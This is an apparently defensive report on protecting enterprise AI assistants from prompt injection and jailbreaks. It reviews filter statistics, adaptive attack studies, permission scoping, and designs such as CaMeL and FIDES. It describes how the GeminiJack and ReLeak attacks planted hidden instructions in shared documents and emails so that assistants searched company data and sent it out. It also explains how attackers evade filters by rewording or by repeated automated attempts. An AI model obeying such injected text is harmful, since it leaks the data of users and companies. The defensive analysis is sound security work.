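The test used 300 questions about scientific abstracts, with four types of malicious page for each. Under ordinary keyword ranking, the malicious page reached the model's input in 94% of cases without screening and 16% with it. Screening wrongly removed 0.59% to 0.65% of clean documents across three ranking methods, slightly above the target, and barely changed the quality of the search results.

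This shows that fewer malicious pages reached the model, not that fewer attacks succeeded. In a follow-up with two small models, the researchers confirmed no successful injections even without screening, so screening had none to reduce. They also fixed the malicious pages in advance and used the same four types in development and testing.

The system may work less well on company email. An outsider who emails an account manager about a real delivery doesn't need to manipulate the search, because the email is already relevant. The system would then have to rely on instruction-like wording, and when Zhou and colleagues used that alone, 42% of the malicious pages still got in.

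### Marking text and training the model

Spotlighting changes untrusted text so the model can recognise it. Microsoft describes three versions. Delimiting puts a random marker before and after the text. Datamarking places a special character throughout it, for example between the words. Encoding rewrites the text in a code the model can read but which looks nothing like normal writing. In each version, the vendor's standing instructions tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

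Microsoft reported that in its 2024 experiments with GPT models, spotlighting cut attack success from over 50% to below 2% without hurting the models' task performance. Ye and colleagues found that models rely more on a passage's style than on its tags, which gives some reason to prefer datamarking or encoding, since both change how the whole passage looks. But spotlighting still depends on the model following the rule about marked text and cannot enforce that rule.

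Model providers try to train models to be more reliable at choosing which instructions to follow. In instruction ranking, often called the instruction hierarchy, the model learns to put the vendor's standing instructions above the user's, and both above anything in search results or other retrieved data. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked source.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 against indirect injection in a related way. The team first generated varied conversations in which an assistant used tools and held private data. An automated attacker then added injections that worked on the model. For each successful attack, the team produced a response that ignored the injection and completed the user's request, and trained the model on these responses.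 The resulting model did as well as other leading models on a public ranking of general ability, so the training did not make it noticeably less useful.

### What Glean's figures mean

Vendors often summarise a filter's performance in a single percentage, but Glean's *AI is its own best safeguard* (September 2025) gives separate figures for its filter. These are 97.8% accuracy on direct injection, 90% on indirect injection and a false positive rate of 3.0%. It compares that last figure with 6.1% for an open-source model and 1.4% and 17.4% for two large cloud providers. Glean uses a second model to check the filter's results and reduce false positives.

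Glean lists three test sets under prompt injection. The first is an adapted collection of well-known jailbreaks, the second measures false alarms using safe sentences with the same trigger words, and the third, XSTest, is a public mix of safe and unsafe prompts. All three contain text a user might type, rather than emails or files with hidden instructions. Glean does not name the test behind its 90% figure for indirect attacks.

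Accuracy is the share of all items, harmless and malicious, that a filter classifies correctly. A catch rate counts only the malicious ones. If b is the harmless share of the test, f the false positive rate and c the catch rate, then:

accuracy = b(1 − f) + (1 − b)c

Glean's 90% accuracy on its indirect test doesn't tell a buyer what share of attacks it caught unless the buyer also knows how many test items were harmless. If Glean's 3% false positive rate also applied to this test, it would have caught 83% of attacks if half the items were harmless, but only 62% if four-fifths were.

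For illustration, if a filter has a 90% chance of catching each malicious email, independently of the others, an attacker who sends ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one through. For n emails and catch rate c, the chance is 1 − cⁿ.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely quite true. Ten copies of one email will usually get the same verdict, so sending more gains nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than the formula predicts. Some targets also resist far longer than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against that 2025 model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts, which is close, and about 99% for a hundred, which is much too high.

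An attacker whose email passes the filter must still get the model to obey it and, to steal data, must also have a way to get the data out.

False alarms are a bigger daily problem. Suppose the example company's assistant takes in 50,000 new items a day, ten for each employee, and 5 are malicious. With a 90% catch rate and a 3% false positive rate, the filter would catch 4 or 5 attacks and raise about 1,500 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 300 would be real. At a minute each, checking them would take about 25 hours every day. If the software dropped flagged items without review, the assistant would lose about 1,500 legitimate documents a day, and one of them might contain the delivery date that the account manager needs.

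The calculation uses an invented number of malicious emails and assumes that a false positive rate measured on prompts also holds for company data, which there is good reason to doubt. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on text that AI agents receive from their tools, such as calendar entries, bank records and confirmations. False positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of harmless tool results in an office benchmark called AgentDojo, enough to interrupt 69% of the tasks. Another classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence.

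Catch rates carried over between benchmarks just as badly. When Liu set each detector's threshold to allow 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on a benchmark that had supplied more than a thousand of its training inputs, but 2.1% on AgentDojo. The best detector on tool results, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% on AgentDojo with no false alarms at its normal setting, but its training data also included similar material. Customers should therefore give more weight to a filter's performance on their own kinds of email and records than to its headline score.

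### When attackers adapt

Liu's attacks were all fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker changes the attack after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the defences' original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used programs that wrote an attack, tried it, scored the result and used the best attempts to write new ones. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

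Most of the defences failed against adaptive attacks. Fixed attacks had succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive ones succeeded more than 95% of the time. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks got past three filters, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time.

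The researchers gave the automated attacks the filter's confidence score after every attempt, an advantage that an outsider sending email lacks. But the human contestants had less information and still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters.

Google found a similar gap when it tested its own model. Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 injections that an attacker had developed against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on the specially trained Gemini 2.5. When the attacker could develop new injections against Gemini 2.5, the best one stole a passport number through an email tool in 53.6% of test conversations and through a calendar tool in 94.6%. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The team acknowledges that Google would have overestimated its progress without the second test.

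In the same study, combining Gemini 2.5 with a warning worked much better. The warning, placed after the retrieved text, told the model not to expose private information. The calendar attack then succeeded 6.2% of the time, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one kind of theft, and a real assistant sometimes has to share private information at the user's request.

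*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft contest that came closer to the example company's situation. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to attack a simulated email assistant. To win, a participant's email had to reach the model, escape detection and make the assistant send a message with the right contents. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which of these steps each email had passed, but they could not see the model's replies.

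Fewer than 1% of attempts in the main phase succeeded. Evading the filter also made the attacks weaker. Among emails that the defences detected, about 19% persuaded the model to use its email tool, compared with 4% of those that escaped detection. The researchers later ran the detectors again on every email that had triggered the tool:

| Detector | Caught in the first phase | Caught in the second phase | Average attempts before a team's first success |
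|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields, two versions | 60% and 68% | 43% and 49% | 89 |
| A language model acting as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 506 |

The attempts column covers the first phase and only teams that eventually succeeded. Combining defences helped further. On the level that required stealing a figure from another email, 60% of the teams attacking GPT-4o-mini beat Prompt Shields alone, 32% beat the judge and 17% beat all the defences together. In the second phase, no team beat all the defences together on that model.

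These results are the best public evidence of what email screening can achieve, and they favour the expensive judge over the production classifier. The detectors raised no false alarms in the later comparison, but the harmless emails were synthetic, so it's unclear how many real messages the judge or the classifier would block.

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) showed that an attack's success can depend heavily on its wording. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused every openly worded request to leak a secret, but when the request was presented as a routine part of the task, the strongest versions succeeded every time. An attacker who tried three wordings of one method had about a 96% chance of success, while 13 attempts to invent a new method failed in all 130 trials. A separate detector caught every version of the reworded attack without false alarms, although nobody had adapted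 those attacks to evade it.

Newer tests suggest that a persistent attacker can get past the filter too. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a filter for web pages blocked 94.53% of the original attacks. But when an attacker had 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, the filter reduced the attacker's overall success rate only from 93.55% to 84.18%. Nearly all the successful attacks used pages that the filter had let through.

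Vendors can retrain a filter on the attacks it missed, but this can also make it raise more false alarms. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), retraining one detector cut successful attacks from about 90% to zero. However, its false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on one type of agent, and to 76.7% on another. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general, including legitimate ones.

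### Scores for recent models

Model providers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and the results have improved quickly. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, had a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

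TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 figures, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. This shows how much harder indirect attacks are to stop. The table adds results for Claude from VentureBeat and Digital Applied (2026). Both companies have since released newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), so these results describe recent models but not the latest.

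| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
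| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Rate per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Adaptive attacks through web pages | 64 | 93.55% | *BrowseSafe++* |

The tests differ too much to rank the models. Fable 5's 0.41% appears to be a rate per attempt, measured over 200 attempts in each scenario, so an attacker who makes 200 attempts could have a higher chance of succeeding at least once. The Gemini result concerns a small, cheap model under a particularly persistent attack. Google's figures for Gemini 2.5 are more detailed but describe a model from 2025, and PromptArmor's attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon show only that newer Gemini models remain vulnerable.

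An attack's success also depends on where the model is used. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts at an attack that often worked through a graphical interface. Safeguards outside the model lowered Opus 4.6's failure rate from 78.6% to 57.1%, and Opus 4.8's single-attempt rate in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%. A vendor that uses the same model without those safeguards shouldn't expect the lower rates.

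A model can score well on benchmarks and still be vulnerable to attacks in ordinary-looking email. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest attacks against GPT-5, which had failed at most 0.2% of the time on standard agent benchmarks. It followed 22.8% of the attacks, even though nobody had adapted them to the model.

### Whether filters are worth having

Some security researchers conclude that filters are worthwhile because they make attacks harder. Others worry more that a high score creates false confidence.

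The contest supports the first view. A better detector multiplied the attempts an attacker needed, and emails that evaded detection were less likely to work. Known attacks on companies also remain fairly crude, such as the phishing campaign Barracuda found. Nasr and colleagues defeated every filter they tested but still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

But automating extra attempts is cheap. Shi and colleagues estimated that developing a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that tried ten prompts per round to extract secrets from an application's instructions. The attacker got past input screening in round 39 and past an instruction ranking written into the prompt in round 247. Most of the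 researchers work for a company that sells AI security testing, and they had switched off the model's safety filters, but sending a few hundred or a few thousand automated prompts is still not difficult.

An outsider could buy the same assistant, test emails on that copy and send the account manager only the one that works. Customers' settings differ, so the attack might still fail, but a vendor shouldn't count on attackers having to experiment on the real target, where someone would normally notice hundreds of emails.

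The strongest evidence that filters give false confidence is that they can stop fewer attacks than their reported results suggest, as PIGuard did on a second benchmark and the web filter in *BrowseSafe++* did against a persistent attacker. *Confidently Wrong* reports that detectors often miss attacks and give them very low risk scores, especially when the injection is inside harmless content. An application that trusts low scores would treat those attacks as particularly safe.

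Using a stronger model as the guard doesn't remove the trade-off either. In *SkillHarm* (2026), researchers asked models to block an agent's harmful actions as it worked. GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% to 12% of successful attacks but blocked 40% to 42% of the other runs. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 36% to 44% of the attacks and blocked 14% to 26% of the other runs.

A vendor should run a filter because it costs little, protects against common attacks, and alerts security staff to attempted attacks. The vendor should not use the filter's score to justify giving the assistant more access. If a malicious email that the filter misses could make the assistant send out customer records, the design is unacceptable even with a 99% catch rate. Microsoft similarly assumes that some injections will get past its filters and tries to block their consequences with rules enforced in ordinary code.

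### Jailbreak filters

Filters work better against jailbreaks than against prompt injection, because the person attempting a jailbreak is usually a signed-in employee. An employee's failed attempts all appear under one account, whereas an outsider can keep changing email addresses. If a filter has an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt, ten attempts will produce nine alerts on average, and the chance that it misses all ten is one in ten billion. The employer can ask the employee about the attempts or suspend their access. If permission trimming works, even a successful jailbreak doesn't give the employee access to files they couldn't already open.

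However, the vendor can't count on many warnings before an attack succeeds. AI4I (2026) tested leading models with about 50,000 fixed jailbreak attempts each and found that at most 0.2% succeeded. Attacks that were automatically revised after a refusal succeeded more often, usually after only one or two revisions. A determined employee might trigger just one alert before succeeding, so the vendor should make single alerts available for review, not just repeated ones.

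Automatic suspension after one alert would still be a mistake. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports tests in which four jailbreak filters flagged 0.1% to 2.2% of harmless prompts. If the example company's employees typed 50,000 harmless prompts a day, those rates would produce 50 to 1,100 false alerts daily. Some genuine alerts would also point to the wrong person, such as an employee who pasted in a supplier's contract or clicked a link that filled in the prompt. Glean's security dashboard shows the prompt, source file, user and surrounding chat, which an investigator needs to find out who wrote the offending text before anyone loses access.

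## Limiting what the assistant can read and do

Some attacks will get past both the filter and the model, so the vendor also has to limit what a successful attack can reach. Permission scoping does this by restricting, in ordinary code, whose authority the assistant uses, which sources it may search, and which actions its connectors allow. At the example company, a well-scoped assistant would use the account manager's own permissions, search only the sources she needs for her work, and be unable to delete a customer record.

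### How permission trimming works

Searching every mailbox and file store afresh for each question would be too slow, so the vendor's software searches an index, which is its own copy of the documents. It therefore needs a copy of their permissions as well. Permission trimming usually works like this:

1. The connector copies each document together with its access list, which names the users and groups that may open it.
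2. The software cuts the document into passages and attaches the access list to each one.
3. When the account manager asks a question, the software looks up her identity and the groups she belongs to.
4. It drops every passage whose list includes neither her nor any of her groups, and gives the model only what remains.

The software has to drop passages the user isn't allowed to read before they reach the model. If it gave the model everything and told it not to mention files the user can't open, a jailbreak could extract their contents. Microsoft says it trims both Copilot's index and its live queries according to the user's permissions. Glean says its agents can access only the data, and take only the actions, that the user already has access to.

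The copied access lists can be out of date. Suppose human resources discovers that the salary spreadsheet is open to all staff and restricts it. Until the connector copies the new list, the assistant can still quote salaries to employees who can no longer open the file. The same problem arises when someone leaves a team but the index still lists her as a member.

Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes a setting that hides a site from company-wide search and Copilot. (SharePoint is Microsoft's system for shared company sites and files.) On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change can take over a week to reach search and Copilot. This setting is not a permission, and permission changes may take effect faster, but a vendor should be able to tell customers how long they take. To avoid relying on outdated permissions, the vendor can also check in the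 original system whether the employee may still open the chosen passages, just before the model reads them. That adds a short delay to each question, but only a handful of passages need checking.

The index also has to apply every kind of rule that the file store applies. For example, SharePoint's Restricted Access Control limits a site to chosen groups even if someone has overshared its contents. Microsoft (2026) planned to extend this control to Microsoft 365 search in late July 2026, which suggests that search results could previously include items from a restricted site that the user couldn't open.

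### Service accounts and connector permissions

A service account is a login that belongs to software instead of a person. Connectors often need one to copy everyone's documents into the index. This is safe if the software still limits each reader's results to documents that person is allowed to see.

Permission trimming fails when the connector also uses the shared account to answer questions. Suppose the example company's assistant looks up customers through a single account that can read every record. The database checks that account's permissions, so it returns the same records whether the request comes from the account manager or a temporary worker in the warehouse. An employee who gets the assistant to look up another team's customers can see records she was never allowed to see, and so can an outsider who attacks through her. The vendor can prevent this by having the connector use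 the employee's own permissions for each request, usually through a temporary token tied to her login.

A connector with the right authority can still allow too much. The account manager may occasionally need to delete customer records, but an assistant that answers questions about delivery dates does not. David C advises designers to assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. On that assumption, a connector that can run any database command puts the whole database at risk, and limiting it to looking up delivery dates leaves only those dates exposed.

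The vendor should therefore let customers grant read and write access separately, and leave write access off until someone needs it. Asking the employee to approve each change also helps, but she may approve one she has not read properly. Even then, a connector without permission to delete records can't delete them.

### Whether permissions contain an attack

Microsoft argues that the user's permissions limit what an attack can reach. This is true of jailbreaks, which give an employee no new access. Permissions also help when the attacker is an outsider, since an attack through a warehouse worker will normally reach less than one through the finance director.

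But the outsider who emails the account manager starts with no access. If the assistant obeys the email, the outsider can reach only what she can open, though that covers everything she uses for work, including her mailbox, chats, files and customer records.

Researchers demonstrated this again in December 2026 with ReLeak, a set of three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacker only had to send an email, which Copilot retrieved when the employee asked it for something else. The attacker could then exploit Copilot's access to the employee's emails, chats and files. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November. Fadilpašić calls ReLeak a campaign in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), but Cato knows of no criminals who have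 used it.

Oversharing widens the attacker's reach further. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, lists some common causes: sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft itself calls oversharing one of the most common risks in introducing Copilot. Security leaders seem to agree. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports a CoreView survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. CoreView sells software for managing Microsoft 365, so it benefits from that concern.

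Oversharing was a problem before assistants existed, but finding the files took effort. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, told John that companies had relied on that effort to deter curious employees, whereas an AI agent keeps looking. He says his company has often seen agents reveal important information to employees who should not have had access to it. An ordinary question can therefore turn up files that an employee could always open but would never have found.

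Oversharing also gives an outsider more people to attack. If only five people in human resources can open the salary spreadsheet, the outsider has to succeed against one of those five, rather than any one of 5,000 if all staff can open it. Suppose each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then 0.5% with five targets and 99.3% with 5,000. The 99.3% figure is too high for a mass mailing, because copies of one email tend to succeed or fail together, but correcting the file's permissions would still remove 4,995 possible targets.

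### GeminiJack

GeminiJack was a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise that let an outsider steal company data even though the permissions worked as designed. *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the security company Noma discovered the flaw on 5 June 2025 and told Google the same day. The flaw also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google service for building AI-powered search.

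A company using Gemini Enterprise chose which data sources the assistant could search. Noma's researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, said the system then had persistent access to those sources for every user's questions. An outsider could place text in one of them by sharing a Google document or sending a calendar invitation or email. Employees didn't have to open any of these.

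The attack began when she searched for something related, such as the company's budgets. The search returned the outsider's text along with the genuine results, and Gemini treated that text as instructions. It searched the connected mail, calendars and documents for what the outsider wanted. Her browser then sent the results out of the company when it loaded an image from an outside server. She still received the answer she asked for, so she had no reason to suspect anything.

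Permission trimming would not have removed the document, because the outsider had shared it with the employee. Gemini was also allowed to search the mail, because the company had connected it. Better access control would have reduced the data within reach, but it would not have stopped the attack. The faults were that Gemini acted on a stranger's text as though the employee had written it, and that the app loaded outside images. Paganini writes that a single injection could have taken years of email, a full calendar and entire document stores, but this is a worst-case estimate.

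Google, working with Noma, resolved the problem by November 2025. It changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also fully separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language-model workflows or retrieval functions as Gemini Enterprise. Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that it had mitigated the flaw and that Noma had described it accurately (*Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*).

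It is unclear how much of the problem Google fixed. Noma reported that the fix addressed the underlying confusion between instructions and content. But Sasi Levi, Noma's security research lead, said in SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* that Google had not disclosed the technical details. Noma doesn't know whether Google cleaned the retrieved text, changed how the software parses it or rebuilt the retrieval process. Since models still confuse instructions with data, it would be unwise to assume Google has solved the general problem. Separating the products leaves fewer places where the same attack could work, but Gemini Enterprise still has to read employees' mail and files to be useful.

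### Scoping by origin

Permission trimming depends only on who is reading a document, while scoping by origin also depends on who wrote it. The strict version is David C's rule that the assistant's privileges drop to the writer's. A simpler version leaves the privileges unchanged and keeps outsiders' text out of the model's input.

Microsoft's 2026 data loss prevention rule for external email, still in preview, simply compares the sender's domain with the company's own list of domains and does not inspect the content. Rewording an email doesn't change the sender's domain, so the rule is harder to evade through wording than a content filter. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, reports that the rule is off by default and that administrators choose which employees it covers. Microsoft (2026) says that the rule also covers agents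 that customers build in its Copilot Studio tool and publish to Copilot.

Office 365 for IT Pros tested the preview and found that the excluded email stays in the inbox but Copilot can't find it. Because the rule also covers old messages, employees may start getting different answers to the same question. The rule also treats a sister company's email as external if that company has its own Microsoft 365 environment, even when the two are formally linked.

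A sender's domain is only a rough guide to who wrote the text. If a colleague forwards the outsider's email, or the account manager quotes it in her reply, the new message comes from an internal address and the rule will presumably let it through. The rule also does not cover a file shared by an outsider or a customer record filled in through a public form, so an equivalent rule for Gemini would not have stopped GeminiJack's shared document.

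The rule also stops Copilot from using emails from the account manager's clients, and she sees only a message that the information is restricted. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the rule only to likely targets such as executives. That is a sensible compromise, since executives usually have access to more information and have human assistants to read their mail, but it would leave the account manager exposed.

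### Restricting sources

Microsoft's other controls still let the assistant read outside email, but they reduce what an attacker could steal by sending it. Restricted SharePoint Search limits company-wide search and Copilot to an approved list of up to 100 sites. According to Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, employees can still find their own files, mail and chats, files shared directly with them, and files from sites they visit often.

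The restriction helps against oversharing, because a forgotten site with open permissions no longer appears in Copilot's answers. It does little to protect the mail and files the account manager uses every day. It also applies to ordinary searches by staff who don't use Copilot, and Microsoft warns that Copilot's answers may become less accurate and complete.

Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) says that customers could no longer switch the feature on from 31 July 2026 and that it will end by 31 January 2027. The feature kept unreviewed sites hidden. The suggested replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, excludes sites one at a time, so an unreviewed site stays searchable until an administrator excludes it. Microsoft will not transfer the old settings, so if a company takes no action, its unreviewed sites could reappear in Copilot's answers in February 2027.

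The change may also cost customers money. Berry (2026), in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027*, notes that ordinary SharePoint licences include the old feature, but its replacement is part of SharePoint Advanced Management and may require further licences. Customers who relied on the old feature should not have to pay more for a replacement that is less safe by default.

The replacement has become stricter in one respect. Employees could at first find files on an excluded site if they had used them recently. Microsoft (2026) announced that from late July these files would no longer appear in Copilot or Microsoft 365 search, and that Copilot's buttons would disappear from excluded sites. Employees can still open the files directly if they know where to look. Microsoft cautions that excluding too many sites leads to inaccurate or incomplete answers. The setting also can't cover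 OneDrive, where employees keep their personal work files.

Glean's indexing rules let customers decide what enters the index. A document left out of the index can't appear in any answer, even for people who need it. Base-tier customers can also get a one-time report of sensitive files and hide them by hand. Automatically hiding overshared files requires the paid add-on.

### Sensitivity labels and the 2026 fault

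A sensitivity label marks a file or email as, for example, public, internal or confidential. Companies can set a data loss prevention rule that stops Copilot from using the contents of items with certain labels. The rule is more precise than excluding a whole site, and it applies even to employees who are allowed to open the item. This also blocks legitimate uses. For example, a finance director can't ask Copilot to summarise a confidential forecast that she is entitled to read, and Copilot's features in Word won't work on the file when she opens it.

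The rule protects only what someone has labelled. Microsoft says it covers files in SharePoint and OneDrive and emails sent since the start of 2025, but not calendar invitations. Labelled items still appear among an answer's citations, so a revealing file name could remain visible. Changes to the rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

In early 2026 Microsoft found that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential despite rules that should have prevented it. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that the fault, first spotted on 21 January, affected messages in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft attributed the fault to a code error and deployed a fix worldwide. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that sent messages presumably included the incoming emails in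 the same threads.

Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". The first claim is fair, because the users had written the emails themselves. The second offers little reassurance to a company that had set a rule to keep those emails out of Copilot. Such a rule matters most when an attacker is using the employee's access, and during the fault a successful injection could have reached confidential drafts that the company believed it had excluded. More careful labelling wouldn't have prevented this, because the error was in Microsoft's code.

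### What one email could reach

The table below compares four settings at the example company. It assumes that an outsider's email is in the account manager's mailbox, that the filter has missed it, that the model will follow the email's instructions if it enters the input, and that the data can leave the company. The company has 12,000 customers. The account manager can open the database records of the 2,000 in her region, although she handles only 200 of them. The database connector can read records but not change them.

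| Setting | What the attacker could reach | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account for the customer database, and overshared files | All 12,000 customer records, her mail and chats, and every file she can open, including the salary spreadsheet | None |
| Her own permissions, and overshared files | 2,000 customer records, her mail and chats, and the same files | None for her own work, since she loses only records she was never allowed to open |
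| Her own permissions, cut back to what her job needs | 200 customer records, her mail and chats, and her team's files | She must request access before covering for a colleague |
| The same reduced permissions, with external email kept out of the assistant | Nothing through this email, but as much as in the row above if the same text arrives in a forwarded message, a shared file or a customer record | The assistant can't answer from anything her customers have emailed her |

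## Designs that keep untrusted text from steering the assistant

Instead of keeping external email out, a vendor can let the assistant use those emails without letting them decide what it does.

Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of defence. A probabilistic defence, such as a classifier or spotlighting, makes an attack less likely to succeed. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even if the model does what the attacker wants. The guarantee covers only the actions that the defence blocks. Permission trimming, for example, is deterministic, but it doesn't protect the files that the account manager is allowed to open.

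Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm. They doubt that a general-purpose assistant built on current models can meet this standard, so each of their designs limits what the assistant can do.

### One model plans, another reads

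Willison proposed such a design, the dual LLM pattern, in April 2023. A planning model receives the employee's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. A reading model processes that text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them and stores each one under a placeholder name. The planning model can have "summary 1" sent to the warehouse manager without receiving its contents.

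If the outsider's email causes the reading model to try to send out customer records, no records leave, because that model can only write text. Rahman and Kim tested this kind of split against their reworded attacks. It stopped every leak, and the agent still completed 90% of its normal tasks. But that agent made only one decision per task, so the test doesn't show how well a split works on longer tasks.

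The split protects the plan but not the data that passes through it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding this flaw in his design. Suppose the account manager asks the assistant to send a price list to the address in a customer's last email. The reading model has to extract the address, and hidden instructions in the email can make it return the attacker's instead. The planning model then follows the original plan and sends the price list to the attacker.

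### CaMeL

The same DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL (2025) to close this gap by tracking where each value came from. The planning model first turns the employee's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. In the price list example, the program would fetch the last email, have the reading model extract an address from it, fetch the price list and send it to that address.

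A custom interpreter then runs the program one step at a time, tagging every value with its sources and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. The address came from an email, so the interpreter tags it as untrusted. If the address matches a known customer's, the policy allows the assistant to send the price list. Otherwise, the software can ask the account manager before sending it.

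The design can also improve privacy. The planning model sees only the employee's request, so a company could send requests to a large cloud model and have a smaller model on its own machines read the mail.

Someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI, but he is nervous about leaving that work to users. In a company, the vendor and the administrators would have to do it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects to CaMeL's use of Python because features such as changeable variable types make it hard to prove, before a program runs, where its data can go. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL with pre-run checks of this kind.

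### FIDES and its labels

CaMeL is one form of information-flow control, which labels data by source and secrecy and uses code to enforce where data with each label may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's version, FIDES. It gives every item one label marking it as trusted or untrusted and another listing who may read it.

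When the model combines two items, the result counts as trusted only if both were. Its permitted readers are the people who could read both:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an assistant to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't authorised to see the numbers yet, has asked about them. A reply that draws on both emails may be read only by people who can read both, which is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant may not send it to Marco on its own. The check prevents a leak here even though there is no attacker.

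FIDES also hides untrusted text behind placeholders. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planning model read the hidden text when the model can't continue otherwise, but it treats everything the model decides afterwards as untrusted.

### The poisoned email, step by step

Suppose the account manager asks the assistant to find the delivery dates promised to a customer and email them to the warehouse manager. Her mailbox also contains the outsider's email, with hidden instructions to send customer records to an outside address. The vendor's software follows a rule for sending mail described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). It allows a message if the model used only trusted text to decide to send it and to choose the recipient, or if every recipient is already allowed to read the contents.

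The table follows the worst case, in which the planning model opens the email and believes it.

| Event | Trust | Who may read it | Rule and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account manager makes her request | Trusted | Anyone | Nothing to check |
| The mail search returns the outsider's email | Untrusted | The outsider and the account manager | Allowed, because a search only reads. The software hides the text behind a placeholder |
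| The planning model opens the placeholder | Untrusted | The outsider and the account manager | Allowed, but the model's later decisions count as untrusted |
| The model looks up the customer records | Trusted | Sales staff | Allowed, because the lookup only reads |
| The records join the email in the model's input | Untrusted | The account manager | No call to check |
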